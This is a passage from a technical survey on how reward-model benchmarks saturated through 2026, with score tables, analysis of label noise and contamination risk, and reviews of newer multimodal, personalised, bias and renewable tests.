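Wang argues that, whether or not Skywork did anything wrong, every reward model benchmark publishes its test items, so developers who keep their training data private can train on them with little risk of discovery. Developers who publish their data cannot do the same, because others can search it. He compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which honest sellers leave because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

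His simplest remedy is a leaderboard label that shows whether a model's training data is public, only its weights are, or neither is. He also proposes benchmarks with closed test data, like Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard. His third idea is to train the same policy model with each reward model and compare the results, but he thinks this would cost too much.

Keeping the test questions private would work well for open scalar models, since the benchmark's owner can run them without showing anyone the questions. It would not stop a developer from submitting many versions and keeping the best. Akhtar and colleagues examined only a few hidden test sets and found no measurable protection against saturation.

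*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects test items from a large pool of unlabeled prompts, so people only need to annotate a small number of them. Developers can't train on the labels in advance because they are created after the items are selected.

### Scores above human agreement

People agreed with about 77% of GPT-4's labels for RMB, but the attainable score on the helpfulness pairs is higher, probably 85% to 90%, because people also disagree with each other.

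The flagship's 89.3% is the average of its scores on pairs and lists. It averages 86.4% on lists, so it must average about 92% on pairs. The list score is more informative, because wrong labels lower the attainable score more on lists than on pairs. If one comparison in ten were mislabeled, a model that judged every comparison correctly would score about 73% to 81% on lists, or somewhat higher if some errors fell in the same lists. But the flagship passed 86.2% of the helpfulness lists, very likely in part because it has preferences in common with GPT-4 that most people do not share.

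The model could have learned these legitimately, since more than 99% of Skywork's pairs contain text by language models and GPT-4o was among the labellers. Skywork's report has one direct comparison with people, on a private set of human judgments. The version trained on 26 million pairs agreed with people 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 74.3% of the time. That is a lead of about 7 points, compared with almost 13 on RMB. By this measure, a little under half of the model's advantage on RMB does not carry over to human judges.

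PPE's votes raise the same doubt, since each label records what one user preferred. Even if users split 80 to 20 on average, a model that hadn't seen the votes would have to pick the more popular answer every time to score 79.8%. Training on votes from the same website helps. When the team trained reward models on public datasets one at a time, 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where PPE's votes were also collected, gave the best result on PPE's votes, 69.4%. That result may also reflect some overlap between the two sets of votes.

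### The best scores up to December 2026

The table lists scalar models separately from language models that act as judges. Dates are when the source was published, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the date is when the test took place.

| Benchmark | Best by June 2025 | Best scalar model since | Best judge since |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1, INF-ORM | 97.8, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 95.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (March–April 2026) |
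| RM-Bench | 86 | 96.0, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 93.0, OpenRS (February 2026) |
| RMB | 73.8, GPT-4o | 89.3, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 82.6, Skywork's ensemble (2025) |
| PPE, votes | 68.6, several judges combined | 79.8, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 82.3, OpenRS (February 2026) |
| PPE, checkable answers | 73.7, J1-Llama-70B | 87.2, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 89.6, Skywork's ensemble (2025) |
| JudgeBench | 80.9, o3-mini (high) | 82, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 96.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro (March–April 2026) |
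| RewardBench 2, all six domains | 77.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5, V2 flagship (July 2025) | 86.0, Skill-RM (June 2026) |
| RewardBench 2, without ties | – | 87.6, V2 8B model (October 2026) | 73.2, Qwen3-32B (October 2026) |

Nearly all the record scores for scalar reward models date from July 2025. The one exception is a newer measurement of a model from the same series, Skywork-V2. In October 2026, Nandakishore found that a Skywork-V2 model was still the top open scalar model with at most 8 billion parameters on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Progress since July 2025 has come from judge models.

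OpenRS, the judge from *Open Rubric System*, is not trained as a judge. It identifies how two answers differ, writes criteria for that particular pair, and adds up the verdicts on each criterion. *Open Rubric System* reports a score of 90.7% on RewardBench 2, the highest for that benchmark, but OpenRS splits each item into pairs, so the score is not directly comparable with the others. When Chen and colleagues, who work at the same company, ran OpenRS on Qwen3.5-27B, it scored 84.0% on RewardBench 2 and 87.5% on RM-Bench, so much of the result evidently depends on the underlying model.

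Chen and colleagues' Skill-RM gives a judge a folder of instructions, checklists and tools to consult as needed. This method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on RewardBench 2 from 81.1% to 85.0%, while pasting the same kind of material into the prompt lowered it to 77.7%. The 86.0% in the table also required material prepared for individual items, such as references or constraint checks, which a developer will not always have. The same item-specific material raised Skill-RM's JudgeBench score from 82.1% to 89.7%, so those two results are not comparable.

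Judges trained specifically to reason or apply rubrics did worse. RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 71.0% on RewardBench 2 and 56.1% on JudgeBench in Chen and colleagues' runs. Results for small rubric judges vary greatly with the setup. Chen and colleagues measured 67.3% for Rubric-RM-8B on RewardBench 2 with five votes per item, but *Beyond Rubrics*, which leaves out ties, reports 54.4%.

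The figures for frontier models come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which compared 21 judges. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 came close behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 95.6%, while GPT-5.4 reached 81.2%. The paper used one verdict per item, whereas JudgeBench's own procedure presents each pair in both orders. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the paper's test and about 57% under the official rules, so the other models' scores are probably somewhat inflated too.

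Claude scores higher than Gemini on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0.875 versus 0.841). With two equally common labels, 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93. The lower reported value would make sense if the percentage left out items on which the judge named no winner.

Their six best judges scored between 94.0% and 95.6% on the original RewardBench, but between 81.2% and 96.4% on JudgeBench. The narrow range on RewardBench suggests that a few percent of its labels are wrong or debatable. If so, the flagship's 97.8% includes some agreement with those labels.

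### Where headroom remains

JudgeBench still separates scalar models from one another, but the best frontier judges tested on it missed only about a dozen of its 350 items, and stronger models have appeared since. The top score on RM-Bench is four points below 100%. The gap is larger on RMB and PPE's votes, but unreliable labels probably account for most of it.

RewardBench 2 has the most usable room for improvement. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which holds item-level results for 188 models, lists it as not saturated. The flagship falls 13.5 points short of a perfect score, and that shortfall is spread very unevenly over the six domains.

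| Domain | Items | INF-ORM | V2 flagship | Points missing from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 41.9 | 67.8 | 5.4 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 83.1 | 2.8 |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 2.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 2.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 99.2 | 0.1 |

Safety and Focus, which make up half the benchmark's items, are saturated. Two AI judges supplied the factuality labels, so some of the remaining 12 points in that domain may reflect labeling errors. Ties is the only domain where the flagship scored below INF-ORM. LMUnit, a judge that checks answers against a list of small tests, had already scored 90.6% on Ties by July 2025.

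The remaining categories are precise instruction following and math, where a program or a person checked the labels. They account for 8.2 of the missing points but contain only 343 items. Precise instruction following should be easy for a judge that can run a program, because the constraints are rules such as avoiding a certain letter, so it is mainly scalar models that have room to improve there.

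The four-answer format also lowers scores. Nandakishore scored the same items both ways, again without ties, and the Skywork model passed 87.6% of the items but won 95.0% of the individual comparisons. In the old pairwise format, RewardBench 2's leading scalar model would already score about as high as INF-ORM did on the first RewardBench in December 2024.

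## December 2025 to late 2026: tests of what general scores leave out

The benchmarks covered so far test text, and most of them use the same preferred answer for every user. A reward model near the top of all of them could still misjudge images, ignore what a particular user wants or favour stereotypes. From December 2025 on, several new benchmarks tested for these failures directly, while one project tried to derive new rankings from existing benchmarks.

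### Images and mixed answers

Meta's *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments of generated images as well as text. Its predecessor covered only text answers to questions about images. The new benchmark has four tasks with 1,000 preference pairs each: creating an image from a description, editing an image, writing answers that mix text and images, and solving visual problems, where an answer may include sketches. The answers come from 23 models and agents, most of them among the strongest at the time.

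For the three generation tasks, nine judges compared every pair in both orders before any person saw it. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or more) agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair. Hu and colleagues dropped about half of the roughly 5,900 rated pairs because the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
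|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

The annotators agreed with each other on 95.6% of the final pairs in the generation tasks, about 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's average on those tasks. The agreement figure is somewhat inflated because the pairs were selected for agreement. If people in general split 70 to 30 on a pair, three annotators will still be unanimous 37% of the time, and in 7% of those cases they will all pick the less popular answer. New annotators would probably match the labels a little less often, but label noise is very unlikely to explain most of the 20-point gap.

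Gemini 3 Pro may have benefited from not being among the nine filtering judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage is probably small, because Gemini 3 Pro led by only 1 to 4 points on the filtered tasks but by 9 on visual reasoning, where the pairs came from known solutions and human checks of the reasoning rather than from filtering by judges.

Some weaknesses from the text benchmarks reappear here. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% when the images came from two different models and 70.4% when both came from the same model. In visual reasoning, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when only the better answer contained an image, and 38.9% when only the worse one did. The visual reasoning gap resembles the one between easy and hard comparisons in RM-Bench, which involved Markdown instead of images.

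Hu and colleagues also had seven judges pick the best of eight answers, and they report correlations above 0.8 between benchmark scores and the results of this selection on every task. With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. They did not train any models on the judges' verdicts.

### Which answer suits a particular user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether a reward model can identify which answer suits a particular person. It uses 2,830 questions by different users from LaMP-QA, a public dataset, each with the user's earlier questions and about five criteria for a good answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer to meet these criteria and the rejected one to avoid them. In one example about a problem at work, the user's criteria include communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer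 encourages a conversation, while the rejected one discusses technical details.

The first RewardBench assumed that a good model could score close to 100%. Ma and colleagues measured the attainable score by giving Gemini 3 Flash the user's criteria. It picked the right answer 97.8% of the time on arts questions, 99.1% on lifestyle and 98.6% on society. Without the criteria, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in any subject, 75.9%, and averaged 74.6% over the three. The best scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, averaged 70.9%.

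Human annotators who saw the criteria rated the chosen answer higher on them in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs, which is good evidence that the labels follow the criteria. But the reward models in the main test could not be expected to score 98 to 99%, because they saw neither the criteria nor the user's history. Two users could ask the same question and need opposite answers, and no model could satisfy both from the question alone. The gap of more than 20 points therefore reflects both missing information and poor judgment, and the main test cannot separate the two.

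Adding the history directly to the prompt lowered the scores of general reward models. Using a separate model to first turn the history into likely criteria restored the scores and often raised them above their original level, but a large gap remained. *RMGAP* avoids missing information by stating the preference in the prompt.

The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Annotators rated their helpfulness between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of 150 function words distinguished chosen from rejected answers 61 to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, though that accuracy is well above chance. Their paraphrasing test is more convincing, since rewriting every answer changed the scores of six scalar models by at most 2.1 points.

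Reward models may also match written criteria more easily than they match people's judgments. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about personalised answers. Reward models trained on such ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the human ratings.

Ma and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts results in use. Across six scalar reward models, its ranking correlated at 0.26 with results in best-of-16 sampling and at 0.37 with results after PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The smallest InternLM2 model scored close to chance and came last on the benchmark, but it ranked second in both experiments. The PPO runs used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easier for a policy model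 to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Social bias behind a high rank

Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who found that RewardBench scores predict accuracy on labelled safety and ethics tasks fairly well, also tested social bias. They used 2,123 pairs from StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with possible continuations, and had each reward model score a stereotypical continuation against one that reverses the stereotype. The measure is

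$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{\text{share of pairs won by the anti-stereotype}}{\text{share won by the stereotype}}$$

Log-odds of zero mean no preference either way. The table converts the log-odds of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 into percentages. The last column gives the rank correlation between RewardBench score and preference for the anti-stereotype, across 13 models built specifically as reward models.

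| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype preferred by the Skywork model | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% | 0.73 |
| Profession | 827 | 42% | 0.51 |
| Gender | 242 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Religion | 78 | 60% | 0.70 |
| All | 2,123 | 49% | 0.74 |

The model looks neutral overall only because its preferences cancel out. This was particularly common for gender. Of the study's 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype, and none preferred the reverse.

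Reward models ranked higher on RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but rank did not correlate significantly with avoiding stereotypes about gender or profession. Adding 11 DPO models lowered the correlations to 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion. These correlations mostly reflect differences between families of base models, since they disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within each family. A developer choosing between two reward models built on Llama 3 would therefore learn little about their social bias from RewardBench ranks.

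The bias scores also need care because they vary with the wording of the prompt and the dataset. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the anti-stereotype in 59% of pairs, but in only about 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, another test of gender bias, but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models studied in depth. The study did not test whether any of these preferences carry over to a policy model.

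### New rankings from old tests

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Scale AI's leaderboard of the same name, keeps the saturated test but changes how answers are compared. It is meant to detect differences between programs that both pass a test, such as when one is clearer or handles more unusual inputs.

For each question, a judge sorts the answers of eight language models into rough tiers, which set the starting positions in a knockout tournament. The judge decides each match using fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and a checklist. As the tournament proceeds, a language model adds finer points to the checklist, based on what separated close competitors. SEAL then combines the rankings from all the questions. GPT-5.5 did the judging and wrote the new checklist points.

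SEAL worked as a cheaper substitute for comparing every pair of answers. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from the full comparison on four tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and tool use, and it needed about 12 calls to the judge per question instead of 28. But GPT-5.5 was the judge in both methods, and nobody checked either ranking against human judgments. Having the judge score each answer separately gave the same correlation on the code test, 0.95, for $17 instead of $59.

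It is more doubtful that SEAL made the old tests useful again. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy (97.8%) but came fifth under SEAL, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from sixth (96.5%) to first. SEAL's principles for mathematics include completeness and clarity, so the new ranking probably reflects presentation as well as correct results. SEAL widened the average gap between models' scores on three tests but narrowed it by a fifth on the tool-use test.

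SEAL has also been tried only on language models' answers. When two reward models both pick the right answer on RewardBench, they produce only score margins on different scales, so SEAL has no text to compare. It could still compare the answers that reward models select in best-of-N sampling, but the results would depend on GPT-5.5's preferences.

### A new subject or a slower climb

Scores are lower at first when a benchmark covers a new subject, but the change doesn't remove the causes of saturation. Multimodal RewardBench 2, for example, has public pairs and takes its prompts largely from existing tests. Its filter removed pairs that judges found easy in 2025, but newer judges will find more of the remaining pairs easy. Small models are also improving on it. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that a reward model with 9 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1 on the text-to-image task, though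 GPT-4.1 was almost nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro in Meta's tests.

Personalized RewardBench may be even easier to train for. LaMP-QA has more than 24,000 training questions with criteria, and Ma and colleagues published the prompts they used to generate the benchmark's answers. A developer could make thousands of similar pairs without using any test items, much as OffsetBias supplied training pairs that resembled Chat Hard. Knowing the highest attainable score would help readers recognise saturation, though it would not slow this kind of training.

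Benchmarks continued to move into new subjects with *LegalRewardBench* (2026) in October and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, in November. *LegalRewardBench* again uses pairwise accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. Such benchmarks help people who need a reward model for a particular subject, but they do not delay the saturation of general benchmarks.

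### Private and renewed items

Zhilin Wang had called for closed test data in July 2025, but no general-purpose text benchmark for reward models with private or regularly renewed items seems to have appeared in 2026. The case for one grew stronger in November, when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported that some base models could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Reward models built on such base models could inherit the leak, the same risk as with Llama 3.1.

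The nearest thing to a renewable test is PMDC, the method in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. It looks for the answers on which two reward models, A and B, disagree most. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, it selects the pairs of answers with the largest

$$D = \left|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\right|$$

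The researchers rewrote prompts from six public tests, collected answers from 20 language models and compared ten reward models. They took the ten largest disagreements between each of the 45 pairs of reward models, which gave 450 items. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer was better.

The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its items, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%. The paper concludes that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the V2 model. That is possible, but the V2 model also finished below a 2023 OpenAssistant reward model, which seems implausible if the ranking reflects general quality. The rescaling may have distorted the selection, since a few extreme scores can shrink all of a model's other margins.

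The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, as expected if one model in each disagreement is right and the other wrong. Because these scores cannot all approach 100%, PMDC would keep separating models however good they became, but it cannot show whether reward models as a group are improving.

Reward models can also score close to guessing on fresh items, as *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) shows with preference data from a chatbot in regular use. Reward models scored only about 55 to 60% on later batches of one kind of data and 50 to 55% on another, then improved on a batch once it entered their training data. Such low scores appear to leave plenty of room for improvement, but they separate models poorly, and some of the shortfall may be disagreement between users. A renewed benchmark would need several human labels per pair to estimate that disagreement, and some hidden items carried over between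 editions to keep scores comparable.
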